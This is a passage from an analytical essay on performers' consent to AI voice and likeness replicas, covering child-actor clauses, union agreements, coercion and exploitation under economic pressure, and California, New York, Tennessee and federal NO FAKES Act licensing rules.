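A child's voice creates a different problem because someone else signs the contract for the child whose voice the company will copy. In June 2026 the Agents of Young Performers Association published an open letter about AI clauses in children's contracts. *UK Agents Condemn AI Clauses in Contracts for Child Voice Actors* (Knapp, 2026) reports that more than 900 people in the UK signed it. In the letter, the association alleges that an unnamed major studio refuses to remove such a clause from contracts for a long-running animated series. It argues that a child's voice should not become a "permanent commercial asset" before the child can decide.

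Studios have reason to want the clause because children's voices change, and a long-running series normally has to recast its child characters every few years. With a replica, a character could keep the same six-year-old's voice for decades.

A parent who signs a broad replica clause for a child permits performances that nobody has written yet, and the child may object to them as an adult. A studio could argue that this is no different from letting a child act in a film. That decision can't be undone either, and people may watch the film for a century, yet few would say that it wrongs the child. But the parent can read the film's script before agreeing, and the film won't gain new scenes after the child grows up.

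Parents are usually allowed to consent because someone must decide now, as when a sick child needs treatment. That reason is also weaker here, because a child can record this year's episodes without licensing a replica, and the studio can ask again when the performer turns 18. If the clause is a condition of getting the part, the parent must also weigh a job the child may badly want against a risk the child will mostly face as an adult. Holding the fee in trust would protect the child's money, but it would not preserve the child's chance to make the decision as an adult.

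A contract could let the studio use a replica for small corrections to episodes the child has recorded, and require the studio to delete it when the child leaves the show. That would meet much of the studio's practical need. The studio would still have to recast the role, as studios managed to do before voice cloning.

### Agreements with consent built in

The 2024 agreement between SAG-AFTRA and Replica Studios, a company that makes AI voices for games, was an early attempt to license cloned voices on terms a union could accept. *Replica Studios AMA with Zeke Alton* (2024), a presentation from the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), lists the terms.

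The agreement requires separate consent for each purpose. An actor can permit Replica to develop a model of her voice for one year, and to use her voice in a foundational model for up to three years. Neither permission lets a game company use the voice, which requires separate consent for each game. Building a model from old recordings also requires its own consent, and this rules out the "now known or unknown" argument.

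Before consenting to a game, an actor must receive a "full and forthright" description. It covers the game's name or code name, its genre, the size of the role, and the expected number of lines, if known. It also covers the character's gender, race and ethnicity, and whether the replica will appear in advertisements. The actor must learn whether the content is religious, sexual or profane, whether it endorses a political position or candidate, and whether a reasonable person would find it controversial. If the facts change, Replica must get further consent.

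This list leaves a company much less room to be vague than the "reasonably specific description" in the film contract does. It would have prevented the imaginary political advertisement, and the man who voiced the voice assistant would have learned who was using his voice. Replica is also responsible if a game company breaks the rules. It must report data breaches and use its best efforts to develop a way to track each replica's use.

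Some voice actors were nevertheless angry. The union said that affected members of its voiceover community had approved the deal, but Steve Blum, a prolific game actor, replied publicly that nobody he knew in that community had. According to NAVA, union staff negotiate a deal with a single employer, and the national board or its executive committee can approve it without a vote of the members.

As with the film contract, the lack of a vote matters less to actors who can decline a licence than to those who never license their voices but may lose work to actors who do. In their risk taxonomy, Sharma and colleagues record the same worry about a union agreement on game voices: that cloning could devalue human work and weaken actors' bargaining position even when each actor consents.

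The 2025 video game contract extends similar rules to many of the largest game companies. Its rules on separate signatures and use in later projects closely follow the film contract's, including the exception for a planned series. Slator reports that the company must disclose the genre, the size of the role, whether the performer has played it before, and whether the content is sexual or violent or includes slurs.

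Consent lapses if the company uses the replica in a way that no longer matches the description. It also lapses during a strike, unless the replica is already used to generate live speech in a released game. The contract also covers replicas made from recordings outside union work, or by typing an actor's name into an AI system. Companies need consent for these in most cases, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. This matters because much of a voice actor's recorded work may be outside union contracts. But the rule binds only companies that have signed the contract, so it doesn't apply to an anonymous client on Fiverr.

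Famous actors can get more control than either contract gives. In November 2025 the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs opened a marketplace for well-known voices, including Michael Caine's. Companies must request a voice, and the rights holder can refuse. Ordinary voice catalogues have no such step. Checking each customer is worthwhile when an advertiser with a large budget wants Caine's voice, but it would cost far more than the licence is worth when a plumber wants an unknown narrator's voice for a website.

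### Clear terms with no limits

Clear disclosure doesn't guarantee performers good terms. Equity's *Urgent Information on Galaxy Video Game Casting* (October 2026) warned members about a casting that openly asked performers to assign all their rights to the game's publisher. For a single fee, the publisher could train AI on a performer's voice, create a voice model, and use the voice and recordings in any way, anywhere, forever.

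The client hid nothing in an exhibit and did not pretend to be doing research, so an actor who reads the terms knows she is giving up control. But she doesn't know what she will be heard saying, and Equity points out that the replica could express views she doesn't hold or speak lines she would have refused in the studio. This is the "any purpose" clause whose validity looked doubtful earlier, and stating it plainly doesn't limit how the replica can be used.

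The cases differ on four points that matter to an actor:

| Arrangement | Information | Scope | Control over the script | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovo, on the actors' account | False | Research or testing, which Lovo ignored | None over the clone | A lawsuit, now paused |
| ReadSpeaker and Potter | Disputed | Businesses and organizations, according to ReadSpeaker | None reported | ScotRail changed voices after she complained |
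| The casting in Equity's warning | Open about the rights taken, silent on later uses | Any use, forever | None | None |
| Replica Studios agreement | Detailed for each game | One game at a time | Advance notice of sensitive content | Time limits, and new consent if facts change |
| 2025 game contract | Reasonably specific for each game | One game or a described series | Advance notice of sensitive content | Consent lapses if the use changes, or in most cases during a strike |

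Control over the script is the weakest point even in the union agreements. An actor in a recording booth can object to a line, suggest another or walk out. Notice that a game contains profanity lets her refuse the whole job, but it doesn't let her refuse a particular sentence. Nor does the promise of an exit fully make up for this, since a game that players have already bought will keep the lines even if she declines the sequel. (Withdrawing consent is harder still, for reasons that depend partly on how the model works.)

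When a writer has finished a replica's lines, companies could let actors approve them at modest cost. A game company must already count the lines to calculate the fee, so it could send them to the actor beforehand. She would need only a few days to object to lines she would have refused to record.

No one can check a replica's lines in advance when it talks live with players, as the AI Darth Vader in *Fortnite* did in 2025, because the software produces each line during the conversation. An actor can rule out subjects beforehand and ask for the right to switch the voice off, but she still has to trust the company's filters to catch whatever players try to make the replica say.

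## Consent given under economic pressure

A performer who dislikes a replica clause can refuse to sign it, but the producer can then hire someone else. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members on the 2023 film and television contract, says that a producer may turn down a performer who declines a replica. The union explains that producers have always been free to refuse anyone for any reason the law does not forbid, and that some already made scans a condition of employment before 2023 but were less open about it.

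A producer can use the offer of a job to obtain a scan and permission to use the replica in that film, but usually not permission to use it in a later film or an advertisement. An actor who refuses to let her replica appear in a later film loses only the fee for that film, but if she refuses the scan, she can lose the first job. How much that loss matters depends on what other work she has.

### Who can afford to refuse

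For many American actors, a job is worth more than its wages because it may decide whether they have health insurance. The union's health plan covers members who earn enough from union work in a year. The earnings threshold was $28,090 in 2026 and rises to $28,933 in January 2027, according to SAG-AFTRA Health Plan's *Changes to Minimum Earnings Requirements and Premiums* (2026). A performer can also qualify with 108 days of work, which the plan calculates by dividing her session earnings by the union's minimum daily rate. At the current rate of $1,283, a day performer passes the earnings threshold in 23 days, not counting residuals. An extra on $231 a day needs the full 108 days, or about two working days in every five.

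Sean Astin, SAG-AFTRA's president, said in November 2026 that "a substantial majority" of members do not qualify for the union's health plan, according to *SAG-AFTRA Launches Universal Healthcare Group to Lobby for Affordable Member Plans* (Patton, 2026). *SAG-AFTRA bureaucracy purges the rank-and-file* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026), an article hostile to the union's leadership, cites a Los Angeles Times estimate that about 14% of the 160,000 members, or some 22,400 people, qualify. Some of the other 86% have other careers or insurance through a spouse, so not all of them are desperate for work. But *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance* (Fuster, 2026) reports that thousands are struggling to pay their dues and qualify for the plan as jobs become scarcer.

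Even well-known credits don't protect an actor from economic pressure. Lennon (2026) reports in *'I Saw the TV Glow' Star Jack Haven Says They Need $4,000* that Haven posted a video in September 2026 saying they needed to earn that amount by the end of the month to have health cover from January. "I will do pretty much any job," Haven added. Haven was not talking about replicas, but an actor in that position would find it very hard to turn down a job because it involved being scanned. Enough actors are in this position that a campaign called "One Job Away" publicizes those who are a few days or dollars short of qualifying for cover, according to The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA's health insurance situation so rough now that it's just praying* (2026).

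Matthew Modine, an actor who voted against the 2023 deal on the union's national board, predicted that the refusal-to-hire rule would divide members into three groups: those with enough clout to refuse, those who would give in "out of financial or career necessity", and those who would refuse and lose work. World Socialist Web Site's *SAG-AFTRA releases full tentative agreement, amidst growing distrust, criticism* (2023) quotes his statement. Modine also wrote that an employer could regenerate a consenting performer "whenever and however" it chose, forever. The contract does not allow this, but his prediction about who can refuse doesn't depend on that mistake.

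One way to test it is to compare three hypothetical performers whom a producer asks to agree to scans. The first is a star with several other offers. The second is a day player, an actor hired by the day, who has a few weeks left to earn the $4,000 she still needs to qualify for health coverage. The job would give her four days' work at the minimum rate, or $5,132. The third is an extra who would earn $231 and hears about the scan in a booking call the evening before.

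The star can say no, and the producer will probably drop the request rather than lose her. The other two will probably say yes. We can then ask whether their consent is valid and whether the terms are fair, and the answers may differ.

### Threats and offers

Critics often say it is coercive to make replica deals with performers who are under economic pressure. If the critics are right, the performer's consent is invalid, and a producer who uses the replica wrongs the performer as much as one who never asked.

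Whether a proposal is coercive usually depends on whether it is a threat or an offer. Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) distinguishes the two by comparing the result of the proposal with a baseline, the course of events the recipient could otherwise expect. Refusing a threat leaves her worse off than this baseline, while refusing an offer leaves her at it.

The day player's baseline is having no job. If she refuses the scan, she is where she was before the producer called, so the proposal is an offer. But suppose the producer hires her without mentioning a scan, then tells her on the second day that she must be scanned or lose the job. Her baseline is now having the job, and refusing would leave her worse off, so the producer is making a threat. The extras who told NPR about surprise scans were in a similar position, because they had already arrived for work.

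The contract does not rule this out. It requires 48 hours' notice before a scan, so a producer can sign an actor in March and announce a scan in May. The union's guidance on refusing to hire does not cover dismissing a performer who already has the part.

The baseline is less clear for an extra whom the same casting office books every week. More bookings are likely, but nobody owes them to her. Nozick noticed that the likely baseline can differ from the moral one. In one of his examples, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what is likely to happen, but a threat compared with what the owner morally ought to do, and "threat" seems the better description. Nozick tentatively suggests that where the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The extra would prefer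 the one that includes her weekly bookings, so "no scan, no more work" would be a threat.

Alan Wertheimer disagrees about cases like hers. In *Coercion* (1987), he argues that a proposal is coercive only if it leaves the recipient no acceptable alternative and threatens to make her worse off than she has a right to be. A surgeon who offers to operate on a patient who would otherwise die does not coerce him, and the patient's consent is valid even though he has no acceptable alternative. The day player may have no acceptable alternative either, but on this account her consent is also valid unless she has a right to the job without the scan. The consent of the extra with no right to next week's booking is valid for the same reason.

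On this account, coercion depends on a prior judgment about rights. If a future contract prohibited producers from making scans a condition of hire, "no scan, no job" would become a threat to violate performers' rights under that contract. Anyone who thinks performers already have a moral right not to face that condition has to argue for the right first, without relying on the charge of coercion.

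David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) tries to avoid this problem. It allows that a proposal can coerce someone even if it improves her position. Roughly, this happens when the person making the proposal is keeping her from a feasible starting position that she would much prefer. Zimmerman imagines a kidnapper who abandons a man on an island where all the jobs are bad, then offers him one in the kidnapper's own factory. The offer is coercive because the kidnapper took away the man's better options at home. Another factory owner on the island, who had no part in the kidnapping, might exploit the man by making the same offer, but would not coerce him.

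A small independent producer resembles this other factory owner, since she did not cause the shortage of work or make health insurance depend on having work. The major studios are a harder case. Jobs without scans are clearly feasible, and if the studios jointly refused to give up scan conditions in bargaining, they would help keep performers out of a position the performers would prefer. Employers also have a say in the health plan, because US labour law requires plans of this kind to have equal numbers of employer and union trustees.

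But a health plan needs some limit on whom it covers, and a studio that makes fewer films isn't preventing anyone from acting in someone else's. According to Fuster, Astin told members in October 2026 that "no agreement can make studios produce more or make audiences watch". Zimmerman's argument is therefore more persuasive against a joint refusal to bargain over scans than against the decline in production.

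Most offers that mention a scan before hiring are not coercive on these accounts. The case for coercion is much stronger when a producer announces the scan after hiring and threatens to dismiss anyone who declines. A performer who signs under that threat has not given valid consent, even if the clause is in bold type and she initialled it separately.

### An unfair share of the gain

In *Exploitation* (1996), Wertheimer argues that one person can exploit another even though both consent and both benefit. In an English case from 1903, for example, the master of a tug demanded £1,000 "or no rope" from a ship in danger. The ship's master agreed. A court later reduced the payment to £200, but it did not suggest that the tug had towed the ship without permission.

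A performer whom a producer exploits in this way may deserve a higher fee or a narrower licence. But if the producer coerced her, paying her more would not be enough, because he still would not have her permission.

By Wertheimer's test, a price is fair if the parties would have agreed to it in a competitive market, where neither could take advantage of the other's special needs. The tug master could demand £1,000 because the ship had nobody else to turn to. The day player's insurance deadline puts her in a similarly weak position. Anyone could have learned of Haven's deadline from YouTube. A producer who learns of the day player's may ask her for things that other actors would refuse.

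Union minimums prevent the producer from cutting the day player's wages, so he still has to pay $5,132 for the four days. The contract's formulas also determine most of what he owes for the replica's work. He has more room to bargain over how he may use the replica. An actor with other offers might insist on "any of her character's lines in the attached script", while the day player might initial the broader "scenes that she is unavailable to film". If the producer got the broader description because of her deadline, he took unfair advantage of her, even if he paid everything the contract requires.

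Wertheimer's test is less helpful when almost every seller is in need. There are far more actors than parts, so competition might drive the price of permission to zero even if no actor had a deadline. A price isn't fair just because many people would accept it. The film contract sets no fee for the permission itself. If a producer scans an actor on a day when she is already working and never uses the replica, he gets some insurance against reshoots for little more than the cost of her time.

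### Better than no job

Producers can reply that they had no duty to hire the day player, that she agreed to the scan, and that she is better off with the job than without it. It seems odd to criticize them for hiring her on these terms if nobody would have criticized them for not hiring her at all. Wertheimer calls the principle behind this reply the non-worseness claim. If it is permissible to refuse to deal with someone, then a deal that benefits her, that she consents to, and that harms nobody else cannot be morally worse than refusing.

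Invented figures help show what is wrong with this comparison. Suppose the wages and health cover are worth $12,000 to the day player, and she would pay $1,000 to avoid the scan. The producer gains $3,000 from her work after paying her, and the scan is worth another $300 to him in case he needs reshoots.

| Producer's choice | Day player's gain | Producer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hire her | $0 | $0 |
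| Hire her with the scan | $11,000 | $3,300 |
| Hire her without the scan | $12,000 | $3,000 |

The non-worseness claim compares hiring her with the scan to not hiring her. But the producer needs someone to play the part, and he could also hire her without the scan. By insisting on the scan, he gains $300 and she loses $1,000. Normally she could offer to take $500 less in wages if he dropped the scan, which would leave them both better off, but she can't make that offer when her pay is already at the union minimum.

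Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) gives a more general reason to doubt the claim. Two children are about to die in a collapsing building. A bystander can save one or both, but in either case the building will crush his arms. That sacrifice is so great that it is permissible for him to do nothing. But if he saves either child, he should save both, because saving the second would not injure him further. Saving only one is better for that child than saving neither, but it is still wrong. Similarly, a producer might be free to leave a part unfilled, but not to fill it on just any terms that are better for the performer than unemployment.

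The analogy is imperfect because the producer usually loses something by giving up the scan. Horton's objection is strongest when crews scan whole casts out of habit, since the producer then loses almost nothing by skipping it. But a film that shows its heroine both at 70 and at 25 may be impossible to make without a replica. In that case, hiring the actress without scanning her isn't a real option, and the producer's reply is much more convincing.

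Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only that the producer may make the offer, and the performer's consent may still be invalid. A surgeon who tricks a patient into a life-saving operation leaves the patient better off but has still operated without valid consent. Similarly, an extra who initials a voucher without understanding that a scan can produce new performances may be glad of her $231, but she has not given informed consent to a replica.

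### Pressure from outside the deal

The day player's difficulty might lie less in the producer's conduct than in the circumstances in which the two bargain. Debra Satz's *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010) offers a way to assess those circumstances by identifying four features that can make a market objectionable: weak agency, vulnerability, extreme harm to individuals and extreme harm to society. Agency is weak when people lack important information about a deal or someone else makes it on their behalf, as parents do for child actors. Vulnerability arises when the two sides' needs are so unequal that only one can walk away.

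Weak agency is mainly a problem for the extra, who has one evening to find out what a scan involves and probably has no agent to ask. The day player's problem is vulnerability. She may understand the deal perfectly well, but she could lose a year's health cover by refusing it, while the producer would only have to find another actor.

Much of this vulnerability comes from the US health insurance system. A British actor who refuses a scan may also lose the job, but she can still use the National Health Service, so the same clause puts less pressure on her. Astin has set up a task force to campaign for universal health care. If the campaign succeeded, it might do more to help day players refuse a scan than most changes to the replica clauses would.

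Her vulnerability is not enough to void her consent. She also took the acting job because she needed the money and the health cover, and few people would say that her consent to acting was void. If such need voided consent, a great many employment contracts would be invalid. Satz's view does not require her consent to be void, since society can have good reason to regulate a market even if the individual sales are valid.

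Consent given out of temporary need is more worrying when the licence is permanent. In film, the producer must usually ask again before using the replica in another production, and by then the day player may have her health cover. The video game casting that Equity warned about had no such limit, so an actor who was short of rent for one month could have signed away control of her voice for life.

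### What the three performers have permitted

The day player appears twice in this table because the timing of the request affects the answer.

| Performer | Cost of refusing | Is her consent valid? | Are the terms fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | One role among several | Yes | Probably, since she can negotiate |
| Day player who hears about the scan before accepting the job | $5,132 and a year's health cover | Yes, for uses that the producer describes clearly | Not if the producer uses her deadline to get a broader licence |
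| Day player who hears about it afterwards | A job she already has | No, if the producer threatens to dismiss her | No, if she gets nothing for giving up her right to refuse |
| Extra | $231, and perhaps later bookings | Only if she understands the scan and can decline it without reprisal | Doubtful, since she has almost no power to negotiate |

Extras' consent is the hardest to judge because any threat to them may be unspoken. If casting offices do stop calling people who object, an extra can recognize the threat without being told. If they don't, she may fear something that would never happen, but her consent is still doubtful if the producer knows about her fear and benefits from it. A producer who wants to be sure of her consent could tell her that declining won't affect future bookings, and make sure the casting office knows this too.

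### Advice, time and bans

Independent advice helps performers who don't understand what they are signing. A lawyer or union official could tell the day player that "scenes that she is unavailable to film" is too broad, and suggest better wording. Under some state laws, whether certain replica clauses are enforceable depends partly on whether the performer had such help. But an adviser can't find her another job before the deadline, so she may still sign the same clause even if she understands better what is wrong with it.

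A cooling-off period would give performers a few days after signing to cancel a licence. British consumers already have 14 days to cancel most online purchases. A similar right would help the extra, who had no time to think before the shoot, provided the producer had to delete her scan and could not take back her wages. It would help the day player less, because she will need health cover next week as much as she does today. She could safely change her mind only if she kept the job after cancelling the licence.

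A ban on making scans a condition of hire would address the pressure directly but be difficult to enforce. Producers rarely have to explain why they preferred one actor to another, and an actor who refused a scan and then lost the part would struggle to prove that the refusal was the reason. It would be easier to enforce a rule that producers may ask for a scan only after the performer has a signed contract, and may not dismiss her for declining. The rule would need an exception for parts that can't be filmed without a replica, just as a producer casting a cowboy may insist on someone who can ride.

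SAG-AFTRA says it never aimed to ban AI altogether in 2023. In its answers to members' questions, it explains that federal labour law limits the subjects on which it can insist on bargaining, and that a ban could backfire because the union has no control over companies outside its contracts. These are reasons for caution about a general ban, but they are weaker against a rule on hiring, which is closer to the wages and working conditions that unions ordinarily negotiate.

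Opponents of bans argue that bans take options away from the people who have the fewest. Matt Zwolinski makes this case about factory work in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007). A worker who chooses a bad job presumably considers the alternatives worse, so prohibiting the job may leave her with one of them. The star would lose nothing from a ban on scan conditions, but if the producer responded by cutting the day player's part, the day player would lose $5,132 and her health cover to protect a freedom she would gladly have given up.

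This is a serious objection, but it applies equally to minimum wages. The union already prevents the day player from offering to work for $900 a day, although she might get more jobs that way. Members accept the rule because if one actor could undercut the minimum, others would have to do the same. Similarly, one actor's willingness to be scanned may make it easier for producers to demand scans from everyone.

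Satz describes how an option can harm people who don't want to use it. In parts of India where selling kidneys had become common, moneylenders began to treat a debtor's kidney as something she could sell to repay them, which put more pressure on debtors who wanted to keep their kidneys. If producers come to expect a replica licence from anyone who wants a part, actors may likewise be worse off than if they couldn't license replicas at all.

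The best policy therefore depends on what producers would do if they couldn't require scans. If they would mostly hire the same people without scanning them, a ban on the requirement would do performers little harm. If many parts would disappear, the performers with the fewest options would bear most of the loss. An exception for necessary scans should keep that loss small, since it would cover the parts most likely to disappear.

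### Can members vote to give consent?

Collective bargaining addresses the pressure differently. Members can threaten together to refuse scans, as Equity's members did in their ballot, and unions can win terms that the day player could never negotiate alone. It is harder to say whether the members' vote for those terms can replace her own consent.

SAG-AFTRA members approved the film and television deals of 2023 and 2026 by wide margins. In 2023, 78.33% voted yes on a turnout of 38.15% (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). In 2026, 91.42% of returned ballots were in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), and Martin Cid Magazine (2026) gives the turnout as 19.25%. Based on these figures, about 30% of all eligible members voted for the 2023 deal and about 18% voted for the 2026 deal.

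| Year | Yes vote | Turnout | Yes votes as a share of eligible members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78.33% | 38.15% | 29.9% |
| 2026 | 91.42% | 19.25% | 17.6% |

The second majority was a larger share of the votes cast, but far fewer members voted for it. Those who didn't vote did not necessarily oppose the deal. Some may have been content with it, and others may not have worked under the contract for years. But not voting doesn't amount to consenting to a replica, just as an actor who fails to return a form hasn't agreed to a scan.

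The voters were also under pressure. In 2023 the union warned that if members rejected the deal, the studios might withdraw some or all of their concessions, and new talks would probably not begin immediately. Until then, most terms of the expired 2020 contracts would apply, but without the right to take new claims to arbitration. Members had already returned to work after a long strike. They could reasonably have voted yes because the deal was better than no deal, the same reason the day player has for accepting the scan.

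These facts don't make the vote illegitimate. A group that needs common rules can't wait until everyone agrees, and a majority vote is a sensible way to settle minimum wages or notice periods. Every actor benefits from a minimum that producers can't undercut, including those who voted against it. Low turnout weakens the vote as evidence of what members want, but a union could hardly function if every abstention counted as a veto.

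If consent is a waiver, only the performer herself can waive her claim over her own face, and a majority of members can't do it for her. Even if every member voted and 99% approved a clause letting producers replicate anyone without asking, the remaining 1% would not have consented. Most of the film contract leaves the decision to each performer, but its exceptions do not.

US labour law makes the union the representative of everyone who works under its contract, including people who are not members, and an actor who wants to avoid the contract has to give up most work for the major studios. This weakens the argument that performers accept the majority's decisions by joining the union. If the day player's need for work makes us doubt how freely she agreed to a scan, it should also make us doubt how freely she agreed to let others vote on her behalf.

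Some of the poorest performers have also lost their votes in the union. In November 2026, according to The A.V. Club, the union resumed expelling members who were at least 18 months behind on their dues, and reportedly removed thousands. Actors who can't afford the dues are among the least able to refuse a job that requires them to be scanned. Unless they find the money to rejoin, they won't be able to vote on the contract that replaces the current one in 2030.

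## What likeness laws add to a contract

Performers who have no union contract, or no vote on the one they work under, still have the legal protections everyone has. Most likeness law deals with uses that a person never agreed to. In 2024 a few US states began to regulate what a performer can sign away, and a bill in Congress would go further.

### Why a licence usually ends the claim

In the United States, a performer whose face or voice appears in an advertisement without her permission usually relies on the right of publicity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024), 35 states recognized this right as of 2020. A court can award her damages and order the advertiser to stop, while an arbitrator under the film contract can award only money.

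A performer's protection depends on where she lives. Some states' laws apply only to advertising, others to any use that benefits the user commercially. Some states protect everyone, while others protect only people whose likeness has commercial value, which might exclude most extras. Some laws cover imitations of a voice, while others cover only the real one. A company that sells voice clones could exploit that difference, because a clone produces sounds the performer never made. But courts have sometimes read likeness rights broadly, and one applied them to a blonde robot that stood in for the game-show hostess Vanna White.

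These laws all prohibit *unauthorized* use. When an AI version of Tom Hanks advertised a dental plan in 2023, his complaint was straightforward because he hadn't licensed anything. The man who recorded the voice for a technology company's assistant may have lost more, but his claim would be much weaker because he signed a contract with the company.

The right of publicity is a property rule in Calabresi and Melamed's sense, meaning that a company needs the performer's consent to use her likeness. It sets no standard for how the company may persuade her to consent, and it does not normally entitle her to a description of the uses, an adviser or an end date. She can still argue that a use fell outside the licence or that someone tricked her into signing, but those are arguments about the contract.

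### California's three conditions

California's AB 2602 does regulate the bargain. It applies to agreements for "personal or professional services", so it covers a fitness instructor as well as an actor. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, where the law now stands, a replica clause is unenforceable if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It allows a replica to do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person.
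2. It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
3. The performer had neither of two kinds of representation. One is a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights for her, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a document she signed or initialled. The other is a union whose collective agreement expressly addresses replicas.

This law makes a clause unenforceable only if it lacks a clear description and the performer also lacked representation, so a contract does not need both safeguards. The law firm Fenwick reads the final law this way in *California's New AI Laws Limit Uses of Digital Likeness*. A California Assembly committee misstated the rule in the opening summary of its analysis of an earlier version, writing that a clause would be unenforceable "unless" it was specific and the performer was represented. The committee described the rule correctly in the detailed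 account below the summary.

If a replica will replace an actor's work in person, her contract might let the company use it "for any purpose, in any medium", or it might let the replica speak ten lines attached to the contract in a hospital scene.

| Clause | No lawyer or union | Lawyer or union, as the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| "Any purpose, in any medium" | Unenforceable | Enforceable |
| Ten attached lines | Enforceable | Enforceable |

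The troubling case is a vague clause signed with a lawyer's help. Suppose the lawyer gets the fee raised from $3,000 to $5,000, the contract states the new fee in bold type, and the actor initials it. AB 2602 then does not invalidate the clause. This is understandable, because a lawyer should notice such a clause, warn her, and get something in return for it. But a warning that the company could use the replica for anything leaves her knowing no more about what it will say or do than she would have known without a lawyer. The lawyer and the higher fee therefore don't resolve the doubt about consent to "any purpose."

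The lawyer must have negotiated the replica licence on the performer's behalf, and an agent who is not a lawyer apparently doesn't count. The law doesn't define "commercial terms", so a performer could argue that they include the permitted uses, and that a contract permitting every use has not stated them clearly. If a court accepted this, the gap would be much smaller.

Under AB 2602, a vague replica clause is still enforceable if a union agreement "expressly addresses" replicas, even if it does so poorly. This does little harm to film actors, because SAG-AFTRA's contract has its own rule requiring a description of the intended use. But a union with less bargaining power might accept a much weaker agreement, and its members would also lose the protection of AB 2602.

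The other two conditions are also open to argument. A clause that doesn't describe the uses still stands if they fit the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original photography or soundtrack, which presumably covers repairing a stumbled word. A company might also argue that some replicas don't replace work in person, because nobody would have hired a 60-year-old actor to play himself at 25 or asked a voice actor to chat with a million players. And a person who only licenses old recordings to a voice marketplace may not be performing services, in which case the law wouldn't cover her licence.

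For voice actors, the most useful part of AB 2602 may be that it applies to new performances recorded on or after January 1, 2025, and does not exempt older contracts. A narrator who signed away rights for all technologies "now known or unknown" in 2005, without a lawyer or union, therefore has a good argument that the clause can't authorize a clone today.

If she wins, the replica clause is struck out and the company again needs her permission under the right of publicity. The rest of the contract stays in force, including any promise to work exclusively for the company. The voice-assistant actor, for example, might win and still be unable to record for a rival.

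As introduced, the California Legislature's *CA AB2602* also covered clauses allowing a company to train generative AI on a performer's voice or likeness, and it deemed the offending clauses unconscionable. The final law contains neither provision. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and the Assembly committee proposed adopting many of the MPA's requests.

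### Other states

New York and Illinois passed close counterparts in 2024. Illinois's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act took effect that August and New York's law on January 1, 2025. Both follow the same design, in which a clause fails only if it replaces work in person, lacks a reasonably specific description and binds someone without a lawyer or union. A vague clause that a lawyer negotiated should therefore survive in New York or Chicago as it does in Los Angeles. The states differ more in what happens when there is no licence. New York's much older ban on using a person's voice commercially without written consent is what kept part of Lehrman and Sage's case against Lovo alive. Illinois extended its right of publicity to unauthorized replicas in a separate law of 2024. (New York also makes advertisers disclose synthetic performers, but that rule is mainly for the audience.)

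Tennessee's ELVIS Act, also from 2024, deals with unlicensed use rather than the terms of a licence. It creates a right in a person's voice and likeness, and a report carried by ArcaMax notes that it also protects record labels that have contracts with artists. That helps a singer whose label has better lawyers than she does, but the label may care more about sales than about what the replica sings.

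According to the law firm Perkins Coie, California's AB 1836 expands the ban on using replicas of dead performers. The producer must get permission from whoever holds the rights, which in California last for 70 years after death. Like the ELVIS Act, the law requires consent but does little to ensure that it is informed.

### The federal bill

No federal law yet gives performers a general right over replicas, but the NO FAKES Act would create one. The current bill was introduced in both chambers on May 20, its fourth appearance in roughly three years (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18 (S&P Global, 2026).

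The bill then stalled. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that on September 30 Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked a Marsha Blackburn bill that would let people sue over AI deepfakes. This was evidently the same bill. Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass it in the second half of November. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

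It deserves attention anyway, because its rules on licences are stricter than any state's. The committee's version, printed as the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would let a living performer license her replica but not sell the right itself, or lose it in a bankruptcy. This goes some way to meet critics of transferable rights such as the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman. A licence would also have to satisfy these terms:

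| | Adult | Under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest term | 10 years | 5 years, ending at 18 in any case |
| Signature | The performer's own | The child's or an authorized representative's |
| Description of uses | Reasonably specific | Reasonably specific |
| Court approval | No | Yes |

A licence that exceeds the ten-year limit would still be valid, but "only to the extent" that it stays within the limit, so a perpetual licence would apparently last ten years.

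Unlike AB 2602, the bill doesn't let a lawyer make up for a missing description. The "any purpose" clause that survives in California because a lawyer raised the fee would be invalid under the federal rule. (How specific is "reasonably specific" would remain as unclear as it is in the film contract.)

The signature rule requires a living adult performer to sign each licence herself. The version introduced in May let a representative sign for an adult, but the committee removed that option. A company with a licence might gain the right to license the replica to others, but it would still need her signature on each new licence. Under a literal reading, the technology company would have needed its voice-assistant actor's signature again before renting his voice to another firm. A court might hold, however, that his original licence covered those customers if it had described them.

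For child performers, the bill would address much of the complaint in the British agents' letter if the studio were subject to US law. A judge would have to approve the clause, and the performer could refuse to renew it at 18. The judge could also ask whether the series really needs a replica, which parents may be afraid to ask in case their child loses the part.

But none of these licence rules applies where a collective agreement "addresses digital replicas". The bill doesn't require the agreement to include a time limit, a description rule or court approval for children. Congress has some reason to leave the terms to unions, which know the work better and can revise a contract every few years. Still, a union could agree to a 20-year term or to a clause that still binds a child after they turn 18, and the performer would have no federal rule to rely on. The doubt about whether a majority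 can waive one member's claim over her own face applies here too.

The bill would let a film or recording made under a licence stay in use on the original terms after the licence expires. Its licence rules would apply only to contracts signed after it becomes law, so the narrator with the 2005 contract would gain nothing from them and would do better to rely on California law. The bill would preserve claims under state laws that existed by January 2, 2025, one day after California's AB 2602 took effect. For films and other expressive works, it would largely prevent states from creating new claims over replicas.

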